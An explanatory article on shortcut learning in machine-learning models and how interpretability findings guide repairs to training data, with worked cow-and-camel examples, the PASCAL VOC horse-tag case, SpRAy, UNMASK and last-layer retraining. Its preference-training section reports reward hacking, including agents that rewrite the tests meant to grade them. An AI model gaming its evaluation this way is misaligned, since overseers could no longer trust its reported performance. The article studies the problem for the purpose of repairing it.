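# Using interpretability findings to repair training data and remove shortcut learning

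## What shortcut learning is and what a repair has to achieve

Shortcut learning is a common fault in which a machine-learning model learns to rely on a feature of its input that predicts the right answer in training but fails when conditions change. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, but little about pneumonia. Recognising the hospital helped it make reasonably good predictions because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

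Interpretability research studies what a model's outputs depend on, and its findings can guide a repair. Once developers know that the network responds to the token, they can crop it out of the training scans, add scans in which the token and the disease do not occur together, or penalise the network for using the token.

### Correlation in the data, reliance in the model

A classifier assigns each input a label, such as "cow" or "camel" for a photograph. The core feature is the one its designers intend it to use, here the animal's shape. A spurious correlation is an association in the data between another feature and the label that does not reflect the task. The correlation becomes a shortcut only if a model bases its decisions on it.

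*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey that makes the same distinction, traces spurious correlations to two origins. Some exist in the world, such as waterbirds appearing on water more often than landbirds do. Others come from how people collected the data, as when every picture of a waterbird happens to carry a photographer's signature. Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task. A water background is a spurious cue for classifying birds by their bodies but a valid one for classifying them by habitat.

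Usage varies between papers. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) calls a correlated feature spurious only once a classifier has picked it up, for example when it labels a bird feeder "hummingbird" although there is no bird in the picture. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) notes that a correlation in the data, such as oxen mostly standing on green pastures, is not in itself a problem. The difference between a correlation in the data and one the model uses matters in practice, because a developer who searches a dataset may find many correlations that the model never uses, and editing the data to remove those wastes effort.

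### Five hundred cows and five hundred camels

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment that has become the standard illustration. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network learns to call green landscapes cows and beige ones camels. Suppose the collection holds 500 cows and 500 camels, with 95% of each on their usual background. One rule could classify the photographs by background alone, and another by the animal's shape alone, which is right 92% of the time whatever the background.

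| Group | Images | Background rule correct | Shape rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 475 | 475 | 437 |
| Cows on sand | 25 | 0 | 23 |
| Camels on sand | 475 | 475 | 437 |
| Camels on grass | 25 | 0 | 23 |
| All images | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 920 (92%) |

The background rule has higher average accuracy than the shape rule, even though it gets all 50 exceptions wrong. This failure shows up in worst-group accuracy, which *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) defines as the lowest accuracy across groups of test examples. Each group combines one label with one value of the spurious feature. The background rule scores 0% on this measure, and the shape rule scores 92%.

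The gap is large in real networks too. For *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto land and water backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network with standard training reached 97.3% average test accuracy but 60.0% on its worst group. For predicting hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where gender was the spurious feature, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. For a language model judging whether one sentence contradicts another, where words like "never" are a misleading cue, they were 82.5% and 65.7%.

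Developers usually make a test set by setting aside a random part of the data, so it contains the same correlation. A random test set of 200 cow and camel pictures would include about ten exceptions, and the background rule would get about 190 right. If every cow later appeared on sand and every camel on grass, the rule would get none right. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that the same flaw affects the validation data developers use to choose between models. Accuracy is also hard to measure in small groups. With five test images in a group, one image changes the group's accuracy by 20 percentage points.

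Somebody has to know that background matters before they can sort the images by background and measure worst-group accuracy. Interpretability methods can help them discover this. Low worst-group accuracy suggests a shortcut but doesn't prove one, since a rare group may simply be harder to classify.

### Why training favours shortcuts

Standard training adjusts a model to minimise its average loss, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ measures how far the output f(xᵢ) is from the correct label yᵢ. Using any feature that predicts the label lowers this average, and the formula doesn't distinguish a cow's shape from the grass behind it. Exceptions to this pairing make up only 5% of the terms in the sum, and a large network can memorise them. The networks of Sagawa and colleagues classified at least 99.9% of the training images in their worst groups correctly and still failed on new images from those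 groups.

A model can rely on a spurious feature, such as the background, even when shape alone always determines the label. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) showed this in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, using handwritten digits split into two classes that the digit alone was always enough to tell apart. They added a "background colour" that agreed with the class in some share of the training examples, then reversed it in every test example. As they raised the agreement in training from 50% to 100%, the test accuracy of a simple linear classifier fell steadily.

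Networks learn shortcuts in large part because shortcuts are easy to fit. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) joined pairs of pictures into single images. One class paired a handwritten zero with a car, and the other paired a handwritten one with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. The networks' performance fell to chance when the researchers scrambled the digits but did not change when they scrambled the vehicles. In synthetic data, the networks relied on the simplest feature even when more complex ones predicted the label better. This is a tendency of training rather than a limit on what networks can do, since *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports networks that use the vehicle half on the same task.

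Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. They generated data in which the core feature indicated the label 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but made the shortcut's signal 64 times as strong. Networks relied on the shortcut more than a statistically optimal classifier would. Linear models showed little of this bias, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and deeper networks had more of it. In images, making an object larger raised its availability, which may be why models so often rely on the background instead of the animal when classifying animals.

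*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels, which gives a way to estimate how much more data helps. Describing the labels with a given rule takes L + N·D bits, where L is the length of the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the number of extra bits needed per example because the rule predicts imperfectly. In the cow and camel collection, a background rule that is right 95% of the time needs about 0.29 extra bits per image, or roughly 290 bits over 1,000 images. A perfect shape rule needs no extra bits, so it gives a shorter total description only if the rule is less than 290 bits longer than the background rule. With 100,000 images, that limit rises to about 29,000 bits.

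On this account, more data leads a network to replace a simple shortcut with the core feature when the core feature predicts better. But more data can also do harm if the core feature is imperfect and a complicated spurious feature predicts the cases it misses, because a large enough dataset makes that spurious feature worth learning too. Marty and colleagues found that networks trained on coloured, watermarked digits switched features as their theory predicts. The harmful case fits Geirhos and colleagues' observation that shortcut opportunities remain even when datasets grow by orders of magnitude.

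### Tools for looking inside a model

An attribution map gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to the model's output. Researchers usually display the map for a photograph as a heatmap. If the highest scores for "camel" lie on the sand, the model may be using the sand as a shortcut.

Other tools work on activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. A concept vector is a direction in these activations that tracks a concept people understand, such as sand. Researchers can measure how much the model's answer changes as the activations move in that direction.

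A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a property. If a probe can tell grass from sand, the activations contain information about the background. The model may not use that information, so a successful probe does not show that the model relies on a shortcut.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that represents a model's activations using a few features from a large set, where each feature ideally stands for one concept. The concepts don't have to be named in advance. A related method, SpLiCE, describes images using a small number of named concepts. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) uses it to show that "desert" is more common in images of camels than in images of kangaroos in a standard image collection. This is a pattern in the data, and a separate test is needed to tell whether a given classifier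 relies on it.

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a concept vector to its activations or subtracting it from them. If a model relies on sand to recognise camels, subtracting the sand vector should make it less likely to answer "camel".

### Preference training and reward hacking

Developers commonly train large language models on preference data, in which each prompt comes with a response that a judge chose and one that the judge rejected.

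A reward model learns from such pairs to give any response a score. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) describes the usual method, which models the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B as σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1. A lead of 2 points gives a probability of about 88%. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

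Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one. It measures the change in each probability from a reference model, usually a copy of the language model saved before DPO training.

A reward model can learn a shortcut just as an image classifier can. If the chosen responses in the data tend to be long, or to agree with the user, the reward model may score length or agreement instead of quality. *DynaCF* (2026) notes that training a second model against those scores can amplify the bias.

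Reward hacking is getting high reward in a way the designer did not intend. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define it in terms of a proxy, a stand-in that correlates with the true goal under some ordinary pattern of behaviour. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy breaks that correlation and serves the true goal worse than before. Average vehicle speed, for example, is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. Reward hacking in this sense is a shortcut, because a system optimises speed instead of commuting time, much as an image classifier detects grass instead of cows. Careful design cannot rule it out entirely. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved that if all randomised behaviours are allowed, a proxy is safe from hacking only when it or the true reward is constant, and a constant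 reward is useless because it cannot favour one behaviour over another.

The analogy does not extend to the source of the error. Every label in the cow and camel collection is correct, but two different rules fit the labels almost equally well. A language model that pads its answers for a reward model that favors length has learned exactly what was rewarded. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) separate these cases for AI systems that pursue goals. In specification gaming the designer's specification is flawed, while in goal misgeneralization the specification is correct and the system still learns the wrong goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives an example of misgeneralization from a video game. The agent was rewarded only for collecting a coin, but it learned to go to the end of the level, where the coin had been in training. Moving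 the coin around during training addresses that fault. More varied prompts will not fix a reward model that overvalues length, so the developer has to correct the reward.

In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reward, failures can also come from the model's own outputs. A classifier learns from the images it is given, whereas a language model trained by reward generates its own outputs and drifts towards those the reward scores too highly. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) includes agents that rewrite the tests meant to grade them. No misleading feature of the input explains that behaviour, so there is nothing in the data to rebalance. Reinforcement learning can produce ordinary shortcuts as well. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), agents saw a certain text cue alongside factual questions that called for a web search. When the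 same cue appeared on a mathematics question, they searched the web instead of running code.

### The repair loop and its three standards

Developers repair a model in a loop. They find a feature the model may rely on, test whether its outputs depend on that feature, make a change, retrain the model and test again. They can change the data, the training objective or reward, or the model's internal features. If they change the internal features, they can sometimes skip retraining.

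A repair has to reduce the model's reliance on the shortcut while preserving its ability to do the task. After a repair of the cow and camel classifier, moving a cow from grass to sand should rarely change the answer. A model that guesses at random does not depend on the background either, so developers also need to check accuracy for all four combinations of animal and background.

The third standard is that the repair does not strengthen another shortcut. If the camel pictures also carried a watermark, as many horse pictures in one well-known dataset did, a model that could no longer rely on the background might rely on the watermark instead, and a test that varied only backgrounds would miss this. Geirhos and colleagues recount how a hiring tool at Amazon kept favouring men even without seeing applicants' names, because it could infer gender from the names of women's colleges. For language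 models, the check must also cover off-target effects, meaning changes in behaviour that the repair was not aimed at. For instance, a model trained to stop flattering users might also become less willing to agree with them when they are right.

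## Finding a shortcut and testing that the model relies on it

To find a shortcut, developers look at what a model responds to across many inputs and pick out features unrelated to the task. They then change a suspected feature and measure whether the output changes. Researchers did both in the best-known case, the watermarked horse pictures.

### The horse pictures in PASCAL VOC

For years, researchers compared image classifiers using PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC pictures. One was a deep neural network pretrained on a much larger collection, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small local patterns in a picture and applies a linear rule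 to the summary. They were compared on average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures containing an object above pictures without it. Over all 20 classes, the network scored 72% and the Fisher vector classifier 60%, but on horses they were almost level, at 81.6% and 80.5%.

The team made attribution maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the model's output score and passes it backwards one layer at a time. Each unit divides its share among the units that fed into it, in proportion to how much each contributed. This preserves the total at every layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output score, Σ Rₚ = f(x).

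For horse pictures, the network's maps highlighted horses and riders, while the Fisher vector classifier's maps often highlighted the lower left corner, where some photographs had a small copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag, all from one horse-themed website. Nobody had noticed the tags for almost a decade. They were about as common in test pictures as in training pictures, so a classifier that detected them scored well.

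Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited pictures to check that the classifier relied on the tag. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a green meadow, the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse. These edits were to individual pictures, but the same pattern held across the horse pictures in the test set. The Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, while the tag made little difference to the network.

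### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, and the result depends on how observant the reader is. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, point out that this is impractical for collections with millions of images. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps into groups so that a person has to look at only a few examples of each. It works as follows:

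1. Compute an attribution map for every picture of one class, such as every horse picture.
2. Shrink all the maps to the same small grid. The team used 20 by 20 cells and found similar results with grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50.
3. Link each map to the few maps most similar to it.
4. Look for groups of maps with many links inside the group and few links to the rest.
5. Inspect pictures from each group and decide whether the highlighted feature belongs to the class.

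The fourth step is spectral clustering, which gives the method its name. W is a matrix that records which maps are linked, and D is a diagonal matrix of each map's number of links. The eigenvalues of L = D − W show how many groups there are. If the maps fall into four groups with no links between them, four eigenvalues are zero. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the first few eigenvalues are only close to zero, followed by a jump. The number of eigenvalues before the jump suggests the number of groups.

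SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horse pictures. In one group the classifier responded to a horse and rider, and in another to hurdles and other parts of a show-jumping scene. In the other two it responded to the copyright tag, with portrait pictures in one group and landscape pictures in the other. Neither clustering the photographs themselves nor clustering the network's heatmaps separated out the tagged pictures, so the groups reflected how this particular classifier worked rather than just a pattern in the photographs.

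SpRAy also found a shortcut that the researchers had missed when they read the heatmaps by hand, this time in the network. The network accepts only square images, so the team had padded the photographs by repeating their border pixels. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue bands, which the network used as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. This is good evidence that the method can find a shortcut nobody suspects, although it is only one case.

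Anders and colleagues later extended SpRAy to ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and more than a million images. SpRAy still compares maps cell by cell, so it suits features that stay in the same place, such as a tag in a corner. A cue that moves around the picture should be harder to find. A person must also recognise what the pictures in a group have in common, and using the groups directly as labels for retraining a model can fail.

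### Why a heatmap is not proof

Different attribution methods can give different maps for the same model and picture. Some methods produce plausible maps even for networks with random weights, as Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) note in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*. Anders and colleagues cite work in which researchers altered a network to produce whatever maps they chose without changing its predictions. Maps also leave it unclear which property of a highlighted object the model uses. If a map highlights a sheep, the model may be responding to the animal's shape or only to the texture of its wool.

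Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, found that heatmaps can highlight a cue that the model does not use. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. For some models, they added an artificial cue (a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to one class in the training data. They then showed tagged images to models that relied on the tag and models that did not, and compared each heatmap with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. On their similarity scale, where 1 means identical, simple gradient maps for the dog classifiers scored 0.71 when the model relied on the tag and 0.76 when it did not. For hand X-rays, the scores were 0.65 and 0.56. A user would struggle to tell from such maps which models relied on the tag.

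Neither a successful probe nor an active feature in a sparse autoencoder proves that the model relies on a shortcut. To test whether the output depends on the feature, researchers can set it to zero or subtract the matching concept vector, then measure how much the output changes.

Adebayo and colleagues needed to know for certain which of their models relied on a cue, and for this they turned the sports-car test into a number. They took images that lacked the cue and that the model did not assign to the cue's class. They added the cue and counted how many of the images switched to that class:

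spurious score = P(model predicts the cue's class after the cue is added)

A model counted as relying on the cue if its score was above 0.85, and as free of it if the score was below 0.1 for every cue and every class. These cut-offs are a convention, and many real models would fall between them.

Editing an image to test for a shortcut can give misleading results. Painting a grey box over a watermark removes the watermark but adds a box, which the model may also respond to. A useful control is to make the same edit elsewhere in the image and compare how much the output changes in each case. A small change in output doesn't rule out that the model uses the suspected feature, because a second cue may be enough to support the same answer.

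### Concept vectors, training images and image patches

SpRAy starts from maps of which parts of an input a model responds to. Other methods start from a named concept, the training images, or the effect of deleting part of the input, and they find different things.

To fit a concept vector, researchers collect some images that show a concept, such as stripes, and some that do not. They train a linear classifier to separate the two sets using the network's activations at one layer, and the classifier's weights form the vector. A widely used method called TCAV then checks, for each image of a class, whether a small step along this vector would raise the model's score for that class, and reports the share of images for which it would. Unlike a heatmap, TCAV can test for a property that has no fixed location. In experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, it detected the tag and the stripes and was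 less prone to false alarms than heatmaps, but it did poorly on the blurred background even when the researchers tested for it. TCAV's main limit is that someone has to name the concept in advance, so it is better suited to checking a suspected shortcut than to finding a new one.

A heatmap of a test image cannot reveal a shortcut that is missing from that image. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, demonstrated this with a classifier for sheep and cows. They put a red square in the corner of the training pictures of sheep and left the test pictures unchanged. The classifier learned to use the square and often labelled sheep without one as cows. Grad-CAM, a standard heatmap method, mostly highlighted the sheep in a misclassified picture, so it did not show that the missing square had caused the error.

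Training feature attribution searches the training images for the cause of a prediction. Training on any image would move the model's parameters in some direction. The method computes this direction for a training image and for the test image, and measures how closely the two agree by the cosine of the angle between them. It then calculates how sensitive this cosine is to each pixel of the training image, which gives a heatmap of that image for one test prediction. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the heatmaps highlighted the square.

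Bacha and George also tested the maps by altering training images. They kept the highest-scoring pixels of an image, blanked out the rest, trained the model on the result for one step, and measured the error on the test image. Keeping the top 20% of pixels lowered the error by 0.078 on average, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. This supports using the maps to identify which pixels matter in training, although the only shortcut in the study was one the researchers had planted.

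Vision transformers, a common type of image network, allow a more direct test. Kang and colleagues studied one that cuts each picture into 196 square patches, called tokens, and can still run if some are missing. They deleted one token at a time and recorded how much the model's confidence in the correct class fell. Deleting the token instead of painting over it avoids the grey-box problem. They then divided the largest fall from any token outside the object's bounding box by the largest fall from any token inside it. A ratio above 1 means that the most important patch lies outside the box.

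On 26,317 ImageNet pictures that all three models classified correctly, the average ratio was 0.64 for a model trained on labels in the usual way, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. DINO and MAE have the same architecture as the first model but first learned from unlabelled pictures, so how a model is trained affects how much it uses the surroundings. By looking for high ratios, the researchers found pictures in which a watermark had the most influence and mammograms in which the model responded to tissue outside the breast.

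A high ratio suggests a shortcut but doesn't prove one. For the usual model, the three classes with the highest average ratios were the space bar (4.99), the hockey puck (3.84) and the ping-pong ball (3.35). These objects are tiny, and the space bar pictures look nearly the same as those in the "typewriter keyboard" class. Some boxes are also wrong, such as one that marks only a few plants in a whole field of rapeseed. The method requires images on which someone has already drawn boxes, and it counts everything outside them as a possible shortcut. Deleting single tokens may also underestimate a cue that covers many of them, such as grass.

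### UNMASK: discovery and causal test in text

Many shortcuts in text are easy to write as rules that a computer can check, such as "the second sentence contains *never*". *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes an automated system built around such rules. It looks for patterns that correlate with a label in the data, then tests whether a given classifier uses them. The main experiment used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

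In the discovery stage, a large language model reads training examples without their labels. It proposes recurring patterns that are not logically needed for the task and writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false. The system runs the code on 5,000 examples and compares the results with the labels. It keeps a pattern only if the association is statistically significant in one part of the examples and again in another. For example, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present. For MNLI, the system selected ten patterns, including "never" and similar words as signs of contradiction and a large overlap in vocabulary as a sign of implication.

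The causal test begins with a cheap screen. The system takes examples that contain the pattern but have a different label from the one it usually goes with, and checks whether the classifier predicts the usual label too often. For patterns that pass, a language model rewrites examples so that the pattern disappears and the relationship between the sentences stays the same. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 had kept the correct label. The system then averages the change in the classifier's probability for the associated label:

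Δp = p(label | rewritten text) − p(label | original text)

A pattern counts as a shortcut if the probability falls by more than a set threshold and the fall is statistically significant.

Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT and RoBERTa on the same dataset, MNLI, and found that BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns but RoBERTa on only six. One pattern combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. Its odds ratio was 10.01, far above that of "never" alone, yet neither model relied on it. A search of the data alone would have put this pattern near the top of the repair list.

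As a control, the researchers ran the system on reviews labelled positive or negative. It found patterns, mostly words that express an opinion, with average odds ratios of about 5. None of the 13 patterns with enough examples to test passed the causal test, and the average fall in probability was less than one percentage point. The researchers expected this, since such words are part of what the task measures. The result does not show that the classifier ignores these words, because a classifier that only counts positive words will give the same answer if a rewrite replaces "superb" with "excellent". The control also used only one model and one training run.

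The rewrites can remove several patterns at once, so the measured fall is an upper limit on the effect of each pattern. The system also misses any pattern that cannot be expressed in a line of code, such as a topic or a writing style.

The same code can sort training examples into groups for a repair, so people don't have to label them. Retraining the last layer of BERT on such groups raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% on a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not. Earlier researchers reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups. The causal test contributed little to this gain. Worst-group accuracy was 70.7% with all ten patterns and 71.8% without the one that failed a stricter version of the test, and RoBERTa showed no consistent benefit. Dropping only one of ten patterns is a weak trial of the test, though, and the test may matter more when most correlations in a dataset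 are harmless.

### Can explanations reveal a shortcut nobody suspects?

A developer inspecting a new model usually doesn't know which shortcut to look for. Adebayo and colleagues studied this situation with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants judged dog-breed classifiers, some of which relied on an artificial cue. They saw the classifier's predictions either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, TCAV scores, or the training images that most influenced a prediction. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible spurious cues. Everyone rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

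| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw explanations were less enthusiastic about the shortcut model than people who saw only predictions, but their median rating was neutral, so they did not reject it. With a warning, only people who saw TCAV scores rejected the model, and only when the cue was visible, like the tag.

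Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations contain more information than people extract from them. They trained 100 models with a planted cue and 100 without it, on images of simple shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to predict which kind of model an explanation came from, and tested it on models it had not seen. Its accuracy with heatmaps was 80% when the cue was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise spread over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy with influential training examples was 89%, 88% and 80%. Heatmaps were informative even for images without the cue, as long as the images belonged to the class paired with the cue.

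They also criticised the similarity scores that Adebayo and colleagues used for heatmaps. In a simple test case, heatmaps of random noise scored 0.965 on the measure for detecting a known cue, against 1.000 for perfect heatmaps. This is a reason to distrust small differences on that scale, including the gap between 0.71 and 0.76 for the dog classifiers. The criticism doesn't affect the study with 200 people, which did not use the scale.

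The reply leaves the developer's problem mostly unsolved. Its classifier learned from 140 models that the researchers had already sorted by whether they used one particular cue, and a developer who doesn't suspect a cue can't assemble such a training set. The result does suggest that comparing many explanations automatically is more promising than asking people to read them one by one. SpRAy is based on the same idea, but Adebayo and colleagues did not test it. Their measure for unknown cues assumed that the user sees only images without the cue, whereas a developer who runs SpRAy on the whole training set will include the images that contain it. The aeroplane padding shows that this can work, but such successes don't show how many shortcuts the method misses.

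### Why the data cannot show which feature is spurious

Even a complete list of the features a model uses would not show which of them are shortcuts. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this for data that consist only of inputs and labels. It defines the features a model should use as the direct causes of the label, and all others as spurious. In its example, pictures of digits have two features, shape and colour. Shape matches the label in 75% of the pictures and colour in 85%. The pictures come from two sources in equal numbers, but the dataset does not record each picture's source.

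Two different processes could have produced these data. In one, shape determines the label with 75% reliability, and colour follows the label more closely in one source than in the other. In the other, colour determines the label with 85% reliability, and how closely shape follows the label varies between the sources.

| Match with the label | If shape is the cause | If colour is the cause |
|---|---|---|
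| Shape, first source | 75% | 80% |
| Shape, second source | 75% | 70% |
| Shape, both together | 75% | 75% |
| Colour, first source | 80% | 85% |
| Colour, second source | 90% | 85% |
| Colour, both together | 85% | 85% |

The two processes produce identical combined data. Under either one, both features match the label in 63.75% of pictures, only shape does in 11.25%, only colour in 21.25% and neither in 3.75%. More pictures would only make these percentages more precise. Lin and colleagues proved that whenever a spurious feature is associated with the label, some other division into causes and spurious features would produce exactly the same data.

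Some methods try to avoid this problem by guessing the groups from a biased model's behaviour, but they succeed only when a hidden assumption holds. Lin and colleagues tested one such method, EIIL, on pictures in which the spurious feature usually pointed to the wrong label. It reached 67.2% accuracy when shape was the true cause of the label and 17.8% when colour was. Invariant risk minimization, which is given the source of each training picture, reached 66.4% and 84.7% in the same two cases. It looks for features for which the same prediction rule is best in every source, and in the table only the true cause matches the label at a constant rate across sources.

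Records of where the data came from can therefore settle the question, and they are often easy to keep. A hospital knows which scanner took an X-ray, and satellite pictures come with a date and a location. But such records help only if the spurious association varies between sources. If every website put a copyright tag on a fifth of its horse pictures, comparing websites would not show that the tag is a less dependable cue than the horse.

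Editing tests show what information a model uses. Whether it should use that information depends on the task, which a person still has to specify.

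## Repairing the training data

Once a developer decides that a feature is a shortcut, they can change the training data so that the feature no longer predicts the label. They can delete the examples that contain it, mask it, correct wrong labels, collect new data, rebalance groups of examples, or add edited copies in which only the shortcut changes. The choice depends mainly on how much the developer knows about the shortcut and on how many training examples break the link between the shortcut and the label.

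### Deleting, masking and relabelling

The simplest repair is to delete the affected examples and retrain. This assumes that only some examples contain the feature and that the rest are enough to learn from, so it does not suit a feature like the background, which every photograph has. Deleting every horse picture with a copyright tag would remove about a fifth of the horse pictures. Anders and colleagues point out that deletion throws away useful features in those pictures, which does the most harm when data are scarce, and that retraining a large model from scratch can be very expensive.

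Masking covers the feature and keeps the rest of the picture. Anders and colleagues describe one version in which a person looks at the model's explanations during training and, on finding an artefact, adds copies of the affected pictures with the artefact replaced by noise. Masking requires a feature with a definite location, and someone has to find that location in each picture. If only horse pictures have the mask, it becomes a new shortcut, so it is safer to cover the same corner in every class.

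Masking also fails when the model can get the same information from elsewhere in the picture. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes networks that learned to tell COVID-19 from other pneumonia on chest X-rays from different sources. The researchers cropped the scans to the lungs and removed other known differences, such as a large age gap between the two groups of patients. The networks still relied on cues specific to each source, possibly because a hospital used a particular X-ray machine only in its COVID-19 ward.

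Correcting labels helps only if some labels are wrong in a way that favours the shortcut. Suppose someone had labelled 10 of the 25 camels on grass as cows. The background rule would then match 960 of the 1,000 labels instead of 950. Fixing the ten labels would remove this extra advantage but leave the original correlation, because the other labels were already correct. In medicine, relabelling also takes experts' time.

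### Collecting new data

New data can break a correlation that came from how people collected the old data, such as one photographer's signature on every waterbird picture. If the correlation exists in the world, a new random sample will show it too, so developers have to look for exceptions, which may be rare and expensive to find.

It is also hard to know in advance whether a new collection is free of shortcuts. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models trained on one collection of chest X-rays lost half of their predictive performance on a second collection. The researchers had expected the second collection to contain fewer spurious correlations because all its scans came from a single region, but models trained on it also did well on held-out scans from the same collection and poorly on scans from elsewhere.

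### Rebalancing the groups

Rebalancing gives more weight to the exceptions a dataset already contains. In the cow and camel collection, weighting each image by 1 divided by the size of its group (475 or 25) makes all four groups count equally, so an exception counts 19 times as much as an ordinary image. The table shows how this changes the average accuracy of the two rules.

| Weight of each exception | Background rule | Shape rule |
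|---|---|---|
| 1 (original data) | 95.0% | 92% |
| 2 | 90.5% | 92% |
| 19 (groups count equally) | 50.0% | 92% |

Doubling the weight of the exceptions is enough to make the shape rule the better one. A real network may need a larger weight, since it also favours features that are easy to extract. Developers can get the same balance by keeping only 25 images from each group, but this discards 900 of the 1,000 images.

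Rebalancing requires a group label for each image and enough varied images in every group. If the data contain no camels on grass, there is nothing to reweight. If they contain only a few, a large network can memorise them, after which their weight hardly matters, because multiplying a near-zero error by 19 still gives a near-zero error. A second shortcut makes the groups even smaller. If 95% of the camels on grass also carried a watermark, only about one of the 25 would lack it.

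### Retraining only the last layer

In an image classifier, the last layer usually computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers extract. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced deep feature reweighting (DFR), a repair that changes only these weights. They train a network on the full dataset, discard its last layer and fit a new one on a small set in which all groups are the same size. To build this set, they keep every example from the smallest group and draw an equal number at random from each of the others. They repeat the sampling and fitting ten times and average the resulting weights.

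They tested DFR on the three tasks from Sagawa and colleagues and on the collection of toxic and non-toxic comments.

| Task | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Hair colour | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

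Since the earlier layers stayed the same, they must already have contained much of the information needed to classify the exceptions. The original last layer had given more weight to the shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by training a network on a version of Waterbirds whose training images contained no exceptions. The network scored 38.4% on its worst group, but 94% once they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5%.

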